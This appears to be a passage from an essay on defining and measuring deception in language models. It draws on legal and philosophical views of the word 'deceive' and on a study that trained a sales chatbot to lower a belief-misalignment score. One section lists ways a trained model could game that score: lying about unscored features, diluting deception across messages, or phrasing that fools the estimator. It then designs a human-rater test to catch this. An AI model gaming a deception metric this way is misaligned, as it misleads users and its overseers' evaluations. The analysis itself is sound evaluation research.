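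Arbel still gives several reasons to pay attention to lay opinion. Laws guide behaviour better if people understand them as intended, people are more likely to trust laws they can understand, and the public can't keep a check on a legal system it doesn't understand. These reasons also apply to a published rate of deception, because customers and regulators will read "deception" in its ordinary sense.

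A researcher who keeps an unpopular verdict can follow the same rule by printing a justification next to the results:

> This measure counts honest mistakes, which about 90% of raters do not call deception. We include them because buyers lose as much from a mistake as from a lie. A high score does not show that the seller knew the truth or deserves blame.

The comparison with law is limited because courts have the authority to set a standard, and the losing side can usually appeal, whereas researchers have no authority over the word "deceive". If they explain why they depart from ordinary use, they are being honest about it, but other people may still reject their definition. Another limit is that Arbel's evidence about lay opinion comes from language models that simulated human answers. He found that the models identified what matters to people better than how much it matters, so they would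 be a poor substitute for raters when the verdict depends on the size of an effect.

The law also doesn't always define deception by intention. Arbel quotes the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, under which, for example, the commission judges a sales practice aimed at children by its effect on a reasonable child. A researcher who audits advertising could cite this effect-based standard as a reason for counting honest mistakes as deceptive, but it would be a weak reason for saying that a particular seller tried to cheat someone.

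### Choosing a measure for a particular use

W. V. Quine had a more practical version of explication. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people should identify the purposes a troublesome expression serves, then find a better way to serve them. The word "deceive" serves several purposes, so one measure may not suit them all.

| Use | Should an honest mistake count? | Suitable choice |
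|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether customers leave with accurate beliefs | Yes | Belief misalignment, under its own name |
| Deciding whether a seller deserves blame | No | A definition with clauses about belief and aim |
| Telling the public how often a chatbot deceives people | No, if raters reject it | A measure that matches ratings of the chatbot's own conversations |
| Training a chatbot to inform people better | Yes, but a penalty may have side effects | A measure tested again after training |

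Abdulhai and colleagues advise choosing a measure based on what it will be used for. They recommend belief misalignment for measuring effects on the listener, and suggest that counting or rating deceptive statements may be better for judging the speaker's intent.

A measure can suit one use and cause trouble in another, even if its verdicts stay the same. Suppose Sam hasn't seen the floor plan but is 70% sure there is a garage. When he is this sure, he is right 70% of the time. The table compares three things he could say to Luca, whose belief that there is a garage starts at 0.5. The last column uses the square of Luca's error instead of its size.

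| What Sam says | Luca's belief | Average misalignment | Average change in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a garage | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm about 70% sure it has a garage" | 0.7 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| "It has a garage" | 0.95 | −0.18 | +0.02 |

Lower scores are better, so training Sam to minimise belief misalignment would teach him to state his guess as a fact. If the score used squared error instead, he would do best by admitting his uncertainty. The problem didn't arise in the 2025 study because the sellers knew the facts, but it could arise for a chatbot that is often unsure. Many raters would probably think better of the seller who admits he is unsure.

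### Testing the measure again after training

Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment to train a language model as well as to evaluate it. In the house sale, they rewarded the model for conversations with low misalignment scores, using about 9,700 pairs of dialogues for training and another 2,400 for evaluation. The best version scored 0.11, which they report as a 77.6% reduction from the 0.49 scored by a related model already tuned to follow instructions. The model they trained started at 0.42, so its own score fell by 74%. Its average reward for the sales task also fell, from 0.52 to 0.40.

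The main text gives no human ratings of the trained model's dialogues. The earlier ratings can't replace them, because in ordinary dialogues a low score may go with honesty simply because nothing has rewarded the model for getting low scores in other ways. Training supplies that reward, and a model could lower its score without misleading people less:

- It could make false claims about something the score ignores, such as damp, because the score covers only five features of the house.
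- It could spread a deception over more messages, because the formula divides by their number.
- It could use phrases that make the language model estimating the buyer's beliefs record the correct ones, even though a human buyer would come away with false ones.

Nobody has shown that the trained model did any of these things. A test would use 200 new sales conversations from the model before training and 200 from the trained one. The seller's instructions should list ten features of each house, including the five that the score covers, so that raters can also check claims about the other five. One group of raters reads the facts and a conversation, without knowing which model wrote it, and says whether the seller deceived the buyer about anything. A different group reads only the conversation and reports what a buyer would believe about each feature before and after it.

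| Beliefs reported by people | Share of conversations rated deceptive | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate after training | Lower | Training reduced deception |
| No more accurate | No lower | The model learned to satisfy the estimator |
| More accurate on the five scored features only | No lower | Deception moved to the other features |
| More accurate on all ten | No lower | Raters object to something that the formula leaves out |

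With 200 conversations from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share rated deceptive would extend at most about 10 percentage points either way. If raters found deception in about half of the original conversations, that would be precise enough to detect a fall of close to 74%.

The correlation between scores and ratings is not a reliable guide, because a wider spread of scores raises it even if the measure is no better. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.09 before training to 0.21 afterwards. If the correlation was 0.50 before training, that change alone would raise it to about 0.80, assuming the slope relating ratings to scores and the noise in the ratings stayed the same. The researcher should instead compare conversations with similar scores from the two models. If people find deception in 10% of the original model's low-scoring conversations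 and 35% of the trained model's, a low score has become weaker evidence that a conversation is free of deception.

Abdulhai and colleagues' other measures, such as the share of false statements, could serve as an easy early warning as long as nobody uses them in training. If misalignment falls sharply but the share of false statements doesn't, the researcher should collect ratings before doing more training. If the ratings lead to a new reward, the next model needs new ratings too, because it will have learned to do well on a different measure.
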